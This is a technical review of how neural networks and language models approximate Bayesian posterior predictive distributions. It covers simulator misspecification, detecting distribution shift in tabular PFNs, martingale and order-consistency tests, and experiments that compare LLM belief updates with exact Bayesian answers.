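Suppose a simulator draws 100 numbers from a normal distribution with an unknown mean and a variance of 1, and a network infers the mean from the sample's average and variance. The real sample has a variance of 2. Simulated samples almost always have a variance between 0.6 and 1.4, so training included no samples like the real one. Under the simulator's model, the exact posterior does not depend on the sample variance. Training makes the network's output approximate this, but only within the simulated range. At a variance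 of 2, the inferred mean could shift or its uncertainty could shrink, because neither error would have raised the training loss.

The exact posterior is also unreliable here. With a broad prior on the mean, the posterior standard deviation is 0.10, but the averages of real samples vary with a standard deviation of 0.14, so the posterior's 90% intervals contain the true mean only about three quarters of the time. MCMC would at least return this posterior, which is the answer under a stated model. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software library for amortized inference, warns that a network's output may no longer correspond to a Bayesian update of any model.

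*Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (Kelly, Frazier and colleagues, 2026) splits the amortization gap for a particular dataset into estimation error and extrapolation error. Estimation error arises because training uses much of the network's capacity on simulations that look nothing like the observed data. Broad priors can make this waste extreme. In one detailed neuron model, 99.98% of the simulations had undefined features. Extrapolation error arises when the observed data are unlike anything the simulator can produce.

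Giving more weight to simulations that resemble the observed data reduces the estimation error. Kelly and colleagues identify these simulations with random forests, which group similar cases together. The weights depend only on the data, not on the parameters, so they do not change the target posterior. But weighting cannot add simulations where the simulator produces none, so the extrapolation error remains.

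To handle extrapolation, Kelly and colleagues add an existing method that treats the real data as a simulated dataset plus an error, which is probably small for most features of the data but may be large for a few. The method samples plausible error-free versions of the data, applies the network to each and averages the resulting posteriors. In the example with the wrong variance, it would replace the observed 2 with values near 1, where the network was trained. It can also indicate which features the simulator fails to reproduce.

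Kelly and colleagues report better accuracy and calibration than standard methods on two synthetic problems and one real one. The result still depends on the assumed sizes of the errors. In *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025) instead learn the error distribution from real observations, which requires a large number of them.

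### When the context is longer than in training

A tempered posterior, the α-posterior mentioned earlier, gives the data less weight by raising the likelihood to a power α below one. For coin flips, this multiplies the counts of heads and tails by α. *Universal priors* shows why a transformer may behave this way on long inputs. Without positional information or causal masking, attention cannot count repeated inputs, because its averages depend only on their proportions. A network trained only on sequences of length n therefore treats a longer sequence as n observations in the same proportions, so α is n divided by the new length.

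Suppose such a network, trained on 32 flips under a uniform prior, receives 320 flips with 50 ones. Then α is 0.1, so the network treats the input as 5 ones and 27 zeros. Its forecast is 0.176, while the exact PPD gives 0.158. The tempered posterior is also about three times as wide as the exact one. Adding more flips in the same proportions would not change the forecast, so the error would remain.

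The paper tests this prediction on a harder problem. Each sequence consists of random counts whose underlying rates come from one of two candidate distributions, and the network estimates the rates. The paper compares these estimates with those from tempered posteriors for many values of α. For each combination of training and test length, the best-matching α was close to the ratio of the two lengths.

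In a separate experiment, networks trained on sequences of 512 counts often became more accurate on longer ones before levelling off. The theory allows for both, since its error bound depends on the training length and stops improving as sequences grow. Tempering therefore causes accuracy to level off rather than collapse, and a user may not notice that the network is not making full use of the data. This explanation applies to this design. Networks that mark positions can fail badly, as Grau-Moya and colleagues' transformers did at four times their training length, though Kang and colleagues' results show that normalized attention can keep errors stable.

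### Whether leaving the Bayesian answer helps

Departing from the exact posterior can improve a forecast when the underlying model is wrong. In the example with the wrong variance, tempering with α = 0.5 doubles the posterior variance, which raises the standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.14. This matches the variation in the real averages, so the 90% intervals contain the true mean 90% of the time. Some statisticians temper deliberately for this reason. *Amortized Simulation-Based Inference in Generalized Bayes via Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) trains one network to cover a range of tempering strengths, so that users can see how much their conclusions depend on the choice. It also warns that reading tempered posteriors as fully Bayesian ones can misrepresent the uncertainty.

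The α that arises from a long context has no such justification, because it depends on the ratio of two lengths and not on how wrong the model is. If the simulator were correct, an α of 0.5 would make the intervals 41% too wide.

On new tasks, Goddard and colleagues' wide-cap networks departed from the PPD and performed better as a result, while the networks in Feder and Urbanke's scrambled-label test stayed close to the PPD and forecast poorly. Both outcomes are compatible with a very low training loss. If a network generalizes well to one kind of new task, that is evidence about that kind of task, but it does not guarantee that the network will generalize well to others.

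A broader training prior offers more assurance and can add little loss. Replacing the restricted coin prior with the full uniform prior adds at most one bit of total log loss over a sequence of any length when the bias is below 0.5. When the bias is 0.8, it eventually reduces the loss by about 0.28 bits per flip. *Universal priors* proves a more general result for the count problem. A simple prior over distributions of rates, built from a few random values with random weights, makes the exact Bayesian estimator nearly optimal for every true distribution within a known range. The prior does not generate most of these distributions exactly, but it puts enough probability close to each of them.

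This guarantee is for the exact estimator, so it applies to a network only as far as the network approximates that estimator. In the paper's experiments, a transformer trained on this prior did better than a strong standard method on two unfamiliar families of distributions. Broadening the prior is harder for real tables, because nobody can list all the ways a task might be unusual.

### Detecting a harmful shift

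Current PFNs for tables train on datasets whose labelled context rows and unlabelled query rows come from the same distribution. In use, the two may differ, for instance when a hospital applies old patient records to a new group of patients. In *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues describe CALD, a method that raises an alarm when such a shift is likely to reduce accuracy. It does not need labels for the new rows:

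1. The user sets aside some labelled rows from the familiar distribution, called anchors, and records the PFN's predictions for a batch of new rows.
2. A short round of training adjusts only the PFN's final layers. It rewards correct labels on the anchors and disagreement with the recorded predictions on the new rows.
3. The method measures the loss on the anchors afterwards.

If the new rows resemble the anchors, the two goals conflict and the anchor loss stays high. If the new rows lie elsewhere, the final layers can change their predictions there without worsening those on the anchors, and the loss ends lower. To set the threshold, the user first repeats the procedure on K familiar batches. The method raises an alarm if the new batch's anchor loss is below the 5th percentile of these values. When there is no shift, the probability of an alarm is at most 0.05 + 1/(K + 1), or about 7% with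 the 50 batches used in the tests.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on 14 datasets with two PFNs, TabPFN and TabICL. They classified a shift as harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, which was the case for seven datasets. Averaging their results over the datasets in each group gives the following rates, with three of the 15 simpler detectors for comparison:

| Detector | Alarm on harmful shifts | No alarm on benign shifts |
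|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Highest class probability | 95% | 45% |
| GradOrth (based on gradients) | 76% | 64% |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 86% | 14% |

With TabICL, CALD has the best combination of detection and false alarm rates in the table. With TabPFN, GradOrth detects about as many harmful shifts as CALD and raises fewer false alarms. CALD's weakest result with TabPFN was on tissue images from a different hospital, where it detected the shift only 19% of the time. The false alarms depend partly on the threshold for calling a shift harmful. On a bank marketing dataset, CALD almost always raised an alarm, which counted as false because the 4.4-point drop in accuracy was just below the threshold.

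The 7% false-alarm limit applies to batches with no shift, not to benign shifts. It also requires the user to fix all settings in advance, whereas Nguyen and colleagues chose a learning rate for each case in their main tests, using data they knew had shifted. They report that a fixed learning rate gave similar average detection, with false-alarm rates close to the limit. Their proof that harmful shifts lower the anchor loss applies only to very large shifts, and its condition held on none of the ten benchmarks where they checked it. They also prove that no detector of this type can separate harmful from benign shifts perfectly, because the harm depends on whether the new rows fall where the PFN makes mistakes, and a detector cannot fully determine that from unlabelled rows.

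Training on shifting data is an alternative to detection but has not solved the problem. Nguyen and colleagues tried a version of TabPFN whose prior includes relationships that change over time. On shifted data, its accuracy averaged 1.4 points lower across the 14 datasets.

CALD compares new rows with familiar rows from the same source, so it can miss a dataset that is unusual as a whole. If the context and the queries follow the same rule but the prior does not cover it, the calibration batches are as unusual as the new ones, and CALD raises no alarm. Disagreement between separately trained PFNs may help detect such datasets, since Hülskamp and colleagues found more of it on datasets outside the prior's support, but agreement does not prove that a forecast is correct.

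## Order effects and other tests of internal consistency

Without a known prior, researchers cannot compare a language model's forecasts with the exact posterior predictive distribution (PPD), but they can compare the forecasts with one another. When the data are exchangeable, forecasts from an exact PPD must meet certain consistency conditions, whatever the prior. A model whose forecasts violate these conditions is therefore not computing the exact PPD for any prior. Tests for Dutch books (sets of bets that together guarantee a loss) use the same reasoning.

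### What exchangeability requires of a forecast

An exact PPD for exchangeable data ignores the order of past observations. It also has the martingale property, which means that today's forecast equals the expected value of tomorrow's. Suppose a coin with a uniform prior has come up heads in 3 of 4 flips. The PPD gives heads a probability of 4/6. A fifth flip would move the forecast to 5/7 if it came up heads and to 4/7 if it came up tails, and

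$$\frac{4}{6} = \frac{4}{6}\cdot\frac{5}{7} + \frac{2}{6}\cdot\frac{4}{7}$$

The right-hand side is the probability that the sixth flip comes up heads, given the first four. Exchangeability makes heads equally likely on the fifth and sixth flips, so the two sides must agree. The same argument applies to any later flip. A model breaks the rule if its forecast for a later flip, averaged over the possible outcomes of the flips in between, differs from its forecast for the next flip.

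A forecasting rule can pass one of these tests and fail the other:

| Probability given to heads | Ignores order? | Martingale? |
|---|---|---|
| (heads + 1)/(flips + 2) | Yes | Yes |
| Previous forecast, moved 5% of the way towards each new outcome | No | Yes |
| 0.9 if heads lead, 0.1 if tails lead, 0.5 if tied | Yes | No |
| Always 0.7 | Yes | Yes |

The third rule gives 0.9 after a single head, but the expected value of its next forecast is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.86. It also gives the sequence head–head–tail a probability of 0.045 and head–tail–head only 0.025. Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025) similarly point out in *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* that designing a transformer to ignore the order of its context does not make the sequences it generates exchangeable. TabPFN, for example, ignores the order of the rows but fails the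 martingale test, according to a review by Aswadi and colleagues. The last rule in the table passes both tests but is useless for most coins, so consistency is not evidence of accuracy.

### The martingale test on language models

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, gave language models a list of observations, told them that the observations were independent draws from one distribution, and had them continue the list. Write $z_i^{(j)}$ for the i-th generated value in continuation j, with J continuations of length m. Two of their statistics are

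$$T_1 = \frac{2}{Jm}\sum_{j}\sum_{i=1}^{m/2}\Big(g(z_i^{(j)}) - g(z_{i+m/2}^{(j)})\Big), \qquad T_2 = \frac{1}{Jm}\sum_{j}\sum_{i=1}^{m-k-1}\Big(z_{i+1}^{(j)} - z_{i+k}^{(j)}\Big)z_i^{(j)}$$

$T_1$ compares the values, or their squares, in the first half of each continuation with those in the second half. $T_2$ checks whether a value resembles its immediate successor more than a value k steps later. Both statistics should be close to zero for an exact PPD. $T_3$ estimates the hidden parameter from each continuation and measures the spread of the estimates. This spread should shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where n is the number of observations in the prompt.

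The researchers computed the same statistics on continuations from an exact Bayesian predictor and counted a violation when the model's value fell outside the resulting 95% interval. The choice of prior for this predictor hardly matters. With 50 coin flips, replacing the uniform prior with one that strongly favours low biases moved the interval by about 0.0001.

| Data | Result |
|---|---|
| Coin, 50 flips observed, 25 generated | Mostly consistent, except GPT-4 on biases of 0.3 and 0.5 |
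| Coin, 50 flips observed, 100 generated | Violations more frequent |
| Normal values with mean −1, 100 observed, 50 generated | Clear violations by every model except GPT-3.5 |
| Invented patients with a symptom and a disease | Violations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

The spread of Llama 2's and GPT-3.5's estimates also shrank too slowly, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had few observations. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in language models is not Bayesian. They call the violations "introspective hallucinations" because a model's forecast changes on average after it processes data it generated itself.

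This conclusion is well supported as a claim about exact equivalence. It is less informative about how far the models are from Bayesian, since any approximation fails such a test once the sample is large enough. Falck and colleagues point out that even a small chance of leaving the task at each step adds up. At 1% a step, for example, 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step continuations would leave the task. They removed outlying continuations for this reason and looked for large violations.

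The models tested are also old: Llama 2, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, on some tasks, GPT-4. On coins, GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5, which did worse than the larger GPT-3. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests, may explain this.

### Later tests on other tasks

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested two newer but small models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, on multiple-choice questions. They had each model answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view, and recorded the exact probability of each option at every step. The average forecast drifted over about the first five answers, violating the martingale property, and then settled into a stage that is at least compatible with it. Falck and colleagues found the opposite pattern in coin-flip experiments, where short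 continuations mostly passed and long ones often failed. However, their models started from dozens of observations, while Llama and OLMo started from only a question.

Putting a few independently drawn answers into the prompt reduced the drift, and fine-tuning the model to match its own later forecasts reduced it further. Forecasts that settle or drift less are not necessarily accurate or well calibrated. On one commonsense benchmark, Llama's settled forecasts picked the right answer 50% of the time, compared with 78% when it answered directly. Adding five drawn answers to the prompt brought accuracy back to 78% but made calibration worse on that benchmark.

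A related test applies to reasoning about a single event. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities a model expressed at the start and end of its reasoning, as rated by a separate language model. If updates depend only on new evidence, the starting probability should not predict the direction of the change. In forecasting questions, debates about values and reviews of scientific papers, it usually did, with high starting probabilities tending to rise and low ones to fall. He, Shirado and colleagues interpret this as entrenchment, but it could also come from starting probabilities that are too cautious. If a forecaster says 60% for events that happen 80% of the time, real evidence will push the forecast up on average, even with perfect updating. However, forecasts tended to be less accurate where the starting probability predicted the change more strongly,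 which fits entrenchment better.

The basic martingale test only works on networks that forecast the data themselves. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) notes that researchers cannot run it directly on the decision-making transformer it studies. Aswadi and colleagues describe an attempt to test a weaker, long-run version of the martingale property on TabPFN, but the result was inconclusive because the test needed so many simulated continuations.

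### What a single order costs in log loss

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (2025, revised 2026), Chlon, Khamis and colleagues accept that language models are not exact Bayesian predictors. They argue that the useful question is how much the models' deviations from Bayesian prediction increase log loss.

Let b be the exact PPD, which is the same for every order of the observations. Let $q_g$ be the model's forecast when the observations arrive in order g, and $\bar q$ the average of these forecasts over all orders. The expected excess loss in order g is the KL divergence from b to $q_g$, which averages log(b/q_g) over outcomes. This logarithm equals log(b/$\bar q$) + log($\bar q$/q_g), so averaging over orders gives

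$$\mathbb{E}_g\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b\,\|\,q_g) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b\,\|\,\bar q) + \sum_y b(y)\Big[\log \bar q(y) - \mathbb{E}_g \log q_g(y)\Big]$$

The first term on the right is the excess loss of the order-averaged forecast. The second is the extra loss from using a single order instead of the average. Like the removable error of separately trained networks, this second term is never negative, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms.

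In the example with 3 heads in 4 flips, the PPD probability of heads is 0.667. Suppose a model assigns heads a probability of 0.75 when the tail came first and 0.60 when it came last, and both orders are equally likely. Its average excess loss is 0.019 bits. Nearly all of this loss comes from the model's sensitivity to order, since the averaged forecast of 0.675 has an excess loss of only 0.0002 bits.

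Chlon and colleagues measured the excess for two language models on sequences of zeros and ones. After 256 observations, it was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 bits for Qwen2.5-14B. With four symbols, it was 0.039 and 0.022 bits. These figures describe smoothed forecasts, not the models' own. Before scoring, the researchers rescaled the probabilities of the permitted symbols to sum to one, which changed little, and mixed in 1% of a uniform guess. This mixing can add at most 0.015 bits to the expected loss but can remove far more, because it keeps the probability of either symbol in a two-symbol sequence from falling below 0.005.

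A loss of 0.020 bits is small compared with the loss from guessing a fair coin (2% of it), but large compared with the roughly 0.003 bits that the exact PPD loses after 256 flips because it doesn't know the coin's bias. By a rough calculation, the 7B model forecasts about as well from 256 flips as the exact PPD would from 30, and the 14B model about as well as the PPD would from 50. The average error in the forecast probability was about 4 percentage points for the 7B model and 3 for the 14B model, but the largest errors were 24 and 23 points.

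The excess was larger on other tasks. In regression with one input, where the model predicted a digit after 100 examples, the 7B model's excess was 0.131 bits without smoothing. With two inputs it was 0.318 bits. The 14B model did no better on either task.

A forecast close to the PPD might also be close to some simpler rule, so Chlon and colleagues also compared the models' order-averaged forecasts with raw frequencies, smoothed in the same way. After four flips, the 7B model was closer to the PPD than to the raw frequency by 0.134 bits. The difference fell to 0.007 bits after 16 flips and disappeared by 256, because the two targets are nearly the same for long sequences. We therefore can't conclude from the 0.020 bits that the forecast is Bayesian. Short sequences provide better evidence, but mainly that the model gives some probability to symbols it has not yet seen. Adding one to each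 count, which gives the PPD under a uniform prior, fitted about as well as the researchers' own reference, which was the PPD under a prior that favours extreme biases.

In this comparison, the 7B model's forecast after 256 flips, averaged over orderings, was 0.0022 bits from the PPD, so order may account for most of the 0.020-bit divergence. But the two figures use KL divergence in opposite directions, so their difference doesn't exactly measure the effect of order.

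On ordinary tasks, researchers can estimate how much sensitivity to order adds to a model's log loss without knowing the PPD, by measuring how much the loss falls when they average forecasts over several orders. On a general-knowledge exam with eight examples in the prompt, averaging over 16 orders lowered Qwen2.5-7B's log loss by only 0.003 bits per question. On questions with up to 60 retrieved passages, averaging lowered the loss by 0.15 bits per token for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.014 for Llama-3.1-8B. The effect of order can therefore be small, but it varies about 50-fold across these cases.

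### Positional encoding as a source of order effects

Attention on its own ignores the order of its input, so most transformers add a positional encoding, which marks each token's position. Chlon and colleagues changed this encoding in Qwen2.5-7B without changing the tokens or the weights. Restarting the position count at each example in the prompt reduced the variance of the forecast across orderings of the examples about 21-fold.

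The change also raised the log loss by 0.03 bits. On a control task in which the first example had a special meaning, it raised the loss from 0.18 to 0.95 bits. Language models need position information for most text, so removing it is not a general solution.

The researchers also trained small transformers on coin flips with four common positional encodings and with none. Without an encoding, these networks pool all positions equally by design, so their forecasts did not depend on order, apart from rounding. With an encoding, the forecasts varied slightly with order. Order can also influence the forecasts of most language models because each token can attend only to earlier ones. The experiments therefore identify positional encoding as the main source of order effects in Qwen2.5-7B, but not necessarily the only one.

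### Uses that depend on consistency

Falck and colleagues tested whether a model's forecasts are exactly consistent with one another, and Chlon and colleagues measured the loss on one-step forecasts. Both results can hold for the same model, and which one matters depends on how the forecasts are used. For someone who needs to predict only the next observation, an excess loss of 0.02 bits may be acceptable.

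Falck and colleagues describe a use of language models that depends on the martingale property. A drug company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial. To decide whether to stop the trial early, it asks a language model to generate results for the other 50 many times. If the martingale property fails, the predicted effect can shift as simulated patients are added, even though the company has learned nothing new.

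A rule that moves its forecast 5% of the way towards each outcome has the martingale property but still fails badly in simulation. On real flips of a fair coin, its long-run log loss is only about 0.02 bits above the minimum. When it generates the flips itself, its forecast wanders until it sticks near 0 or 1. After 1,000 simulated flips from a starting forecast of 0.5, the forecast is below 0.1 or above 0.9 in more than three quarters of runs. A posterior read from these continuations would imply that the coin nearly always lands on the same side. A test of order would detect this fault, which the martingale test does not detect.

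Consistency also matters for separating epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks with more data, from aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that remains. Mittal and colleagues compare a fair coin with one that always lands on the same side, where nobody knows which. The probability of heads on the first flip is 0.5 for both coins, but the probability of two heads in a row is 1/4 for the fair coin and 1/2 for the other, because its first flip reveals which side it always lands on. Distinguishing the two kinds of uncertainty can guide decisions such as which patients to test, and in their experiments multi-step simulation led to better choices than single forecasts.

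For any exchangeable sequence of coin flips, the epistemic part of the uncertainty is the probability that the next two flips are both heads minus the square of the probability that the next flip is heads. After 3 heads in 4 flips, this is 20/42 − (4/6)², or 0.032, which is the variance of the posterior. After 50 heads in 100 flips, it is only 0.0024, so a tiny inconsistency between forecasts can reduce the estimate to zero. For example, the exact forecast after one more head is 0.505. A network that stays at 0.5 loses only about 0.00007 bits, but its implied epistemic uncertainty is zero, as if the coin were known to be fair. Falck and colleagues therefore require errors in this quantity to be well below 1/n after n observations.

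Some methods first try to restore consistency. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) includes ways to make a language model's forecasts closer to exchangeable. For TabPFN, Aswadi and colleagues describe a method that uses the network only for the first forecast and then switches to a statistical rule with the exact martingale property. *TabMGP* (2025) instead uses TabPFN for every forecast in the simulation. TabPFN failed even a weaker version of the martingale test in that paper, but the resulting intervals contained the true values almost as often as they should.

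## Language models compared with exact Bayesian answers

Measuring how close a language model's forecasts come to an exact Bayesian answer requires a reference answer, which consistency tests do not provide. The reference is hard to choose when the model's prior is unknown. Experimenters can state a prior and score the model against the answer it implies, look for the prior that best fits the model's forecasts, or ask the model for its own prior and likelihoods and check whether its later answers follow from them.

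### Coin flips

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, prompted small open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral 7B, to complete 50 versions of a sentence about a coin landing on one side. Every model gave heads more probability than tails. Stating the coin's bias toward heads in the prompt made little difference. Models without instruction tuning gave heads a probability of about 60–80% whatever the stated bias. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mainly when the stated bias was 0% or 100%. In the Pythia family, models with 12 billion parameters matched the stated bias no better than models with 70 million.

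Actual flips had more effect. Three flips in the prompt clearly improved the forecasts, although even 100 did not bring them fully into line with the coin's bias. To study the updates one by one, the researchers used sequences of 100 flips in which the probability of heads was 0.75 for the first half and 0.25 for the second. They compared the models with a Bayesian rule that discounts old flips by a factor γ at each step:

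$$\alpha \leftarrow \gamma\alpha + [\text{heads}], \qquad \beta \leftarrow \gamma\beta + [\text{tails}], \qquad \text{forecast} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Here [heads] is 1 if the latest flip was heads and 0 otherwise. With γ = 1 and both counts starting at 1, this is the exact rule for a uniform prior. The best-fitting γ was 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version, and between 0.31 and 0.91 for the other models.

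Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models' errors come mostly from poor priors and that their updates are broadly Bayesian. The low values of γ are hard to reconcile with that conclusion. After 50 heads in a row, one tail lowers the exact Bayesian forecast of heads from 0.98 to 0.96. Under the discounted rule, the forecast falls from nearly 1 to about γ, which is 0.88 for Llama and 0.47 for the instruction-tuned Llama. Some discounting is reasonable, because the coin did change in this experiment and a Bayesian who thought it might change would also give old flips less weight. But a γ of 0.47 amounts to a memory of about two flips, which is far too short for a coin that changed once in 100 flips.

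In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested larger models on coins with fixed biases of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. They showed seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, 100 flips in separate messages. After each flip, they asked the model to predict the next one and recorded the probability it assigned to "heads". They compared this probability with the exact PPD under a uniform prior.

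The forecasts usually moved in the right direction, and larger models separated the three coins more clearly. However, small models often stayed too close to 0.5, while large ones often moved too far towards 0 or 1. For a coin with a bias of 0.75, overshooting adds more log loss than undershooting by the same amount. A forecast of 0.95 adds 0.32 bits per flip, compared with 0.12 for a forecast of 0.55.

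The large models' overconfidence may come partly from being asked to predict the next flip. If a coin favours heads, "heads" is always the best single answer, and instruction tuning rewards models for giving the best answer. A model could then put 95% on "heads" without estimating that the coin lands heads 95% of the time. Small models' forecasts could also change visibly when all the flips were given in one message.

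In another BayesBench task, the models read 50 film ratings by one user, inferred which of four types the user belonged to, and predicted the user's rating of another film. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but this did not reliably make their rating predictions more accurate. Some gap between the models' predictions and the Bayesian reference was inevitable, because the reference used the full distribution of ratings for each type and the models saw only averages.

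### Functions of continuous inputs

Researchers can also estimate a model's prior by finding the prior that makes its predictions most probable. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for functions drawn from Gaussian processes. It tested Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on functions with one to four inputs, using 50 noisy example points per function. Gaussian process regression gave a lower bound on the achievable error, and a rule that copies the outcome of the nearest example gave an upper reference for the error.

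The models' errors approached the lower bound as the number of examples grew. This is only modest evidence of Bayesian prediction, since the prior matters less with more data. The estimated prior is more informative. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* reports that kernels that produce rough functions fit the models' predictions best. A predictor whose prior favours rough functions learns less from distant points, so it needs more examples than necessary to learn a smooth function. Further training on smooth functions shifted the models' estimated prior towards them.

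### Checking a model against its own numbers

For most questions people ask a language model, no one can write down a correct likelihood. The model can still supply one. For two hypotheses A and B and a piece of evidence E, Bayes' rule requires

$$\log\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} - \log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \log\frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)}$$

The left side is how far the model's log odds moved, and the right side is how far they should have moved according to the model's own likelihoods. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) introduces a score for this, the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, and reports that larger and more capable models were more coherent across five families of pretrained models. Later work scores models by the correlation between actual and required updates, which misses errors of scale, because a model that always moved half as far as it should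 would still have a perfect correlation.

In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) measured how far language models deviate from exact Bayesian updating, which they call the information processing gap. They compared several ways of having a model take evidence into account. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often led to better task results than exact Bayesian ones.

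Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong. Exact updating can be harmful in that case. Suppose a model treats three symptoms as independent and assigns each a probability four times as high with disease A as with disease B. If a patient has all three and the prior odds are even, Bayes' rule gives odds of 64 to 1 in favour of A, or 98%. But if the symptoms always occur together, they are one piece of evidence, and the correct probability is 80%. A heuristic that gives 85% would then be more accurate than exact updating, although it violates Bayes' rule.

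### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests whether training can improve language models' updates. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, then learns which flight the user wanted. The user has hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. There are only 624 possible users, so a program called the Bayesian Assistant can do exact inference from a uniform prior.

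The Bayesian Assistant was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for guessing. Most language models barely improved. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51%, GPT-4.1 Mini from 40% to 42%, and Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37%. The best, Llama 3 70B, reached 58%. Human participants went from 39% to 47%. Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning did not help these models much.

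The researchers then fine-tuned three smaller models in two ways, using only flights. One version of each model learned from the flights users chose, and the other from the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes. The table gives final-round accuracy in per cent for the original model, the model trained on users' choices and the model trained on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, in that order.

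| Model | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 / 61 / 76 | 37 / 53 / 66 | 54 / 61 / 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38 / 62 / 75 | 41 / 56 / 65 | 59 / 63 / 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 / 53 / 68 | 36 / 48 / 59 | 43 / 66 / 69 |

A teacher's guesses can be better training data than the right answers. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the guesses teach a model to stay uncertain, but the theory of log loss points to a more specific reason. With unlimited data, a model trained on true choices would learn the PPD, and no recommender could be right more often than one that picks the PPD's most likely option. The Bayesian teacher's advantage must therefore come from limits on data or training. The training data had ten five-round conversations per user, or 31,200 recommendations in all. Early in a conversation, a user's choice is largely unpredictable, which makes it a noisy training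 signal for what to recommend. The Bayesian Assistant's guess averages out much of that noise.

With real people as users, the results depended more on the prior. The original models did well from the start, apparently because their prior favored users who prefer cheap flights, but they did not improve over the rounds. The fine-tuned models did improve, and those trained on the Bayesian Assistant did better than the Assistant itself. The Assistant's likelihood assumes that people always choose according to fixed preferences, an assumption that real people violate.

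Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the fine-tuned Gemma models more closely in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. The model trained on the Bayesian Assistant made the same recommendation as the Assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on true choices. Changing the order of the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either model. When the Bayesian-trained model disagreed with the Assistant, it usually favoured the Assistant's second choice over its third.

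Linear maps from the middle layers recovered the Assistant's beliefs about the user more accurately from the Bayesian-trained model than from the model trained on true choices, with a KL divergence of 0.35 against 0.45 for the beliefs after the final round. Transplanting the Bayesian-trained model's internal beliefs into the other model made its recommendations more Bayesian, but still less Bayesian than the donor's. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the two models differ both in their beliefs and in how they turn beliefs into recommendations. However, the choice probabilities were not more accurate in conversations where the decoded beliefs were more accurate.

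### Posteriors worked out in writing

Models compute most of the forecasts discussed so far in one forward pass, and the log-loss argument covers only forecasts of this kind. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It can calculate a posterior this way, much as a statistician would on paper, and the result can be right even if the model's single-pass forecasts are poor.

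*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compared language models' stated probabilities with Bayesian posteriors. Its first environment, ProteinWorld, consists of invented proteins with randomly chosen properties, so a model cannot rely on anything it has read. The prompt gives a prior over eight proteins, the distribution of eight attributes for each protein, and a description of six possible experiments. After each result, the model states a probability for every protein. In the simple version, an experiment reveals one normally distributed attribute, and the exact posterior has a formula. In the hard version, the attributes depend on one another and each experiment gives a noisy function of several, so the likelihood is an integral with no formula, and the paper estimates the reference posterior using 30,000 random draws per protein. Five worlds with eight proteins each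 gave 40 runs.

The second environment is the game 20 Questions, with 40 target animals. Nobody can specify the true probability that a sea otter, for example, counts as "large", so the Bayesian reference combines the model's own probabilities for the individual answers. Like the tests of Chen and colleagues, this comparison measures agreement with the model's own probabilities.

In both environments, a program used the model's current beliefs to choose the experiment or question expected to be most informative, so the tests measure the quality of the model's beliefs and not its ability to plan. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) suggests that this distinction matters, because written reasoning improved inference but left a persistent gap in gathering information.

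Filbry and colleagues tested Qwen-2.5-32B, Phi-4, two Gemma 4 models and Qwen-3.6-35B without reasoning. Their KL divergence from the reference became large after only a few experiments. By the end, the models gave the true answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian that chose its own experiments did.

One case with four proteins shows the typical error of the newer models. After one measurement, the exact posterior gave one protein a probability of 0.967 and another 0.033. Gemma-4-31B gave them 0.643 and 0.357. It ranked the same protein first and correctly excluded the other two, but the KL divergence between the two distributions was 0.46 bits. The older models often did no better than guessing.

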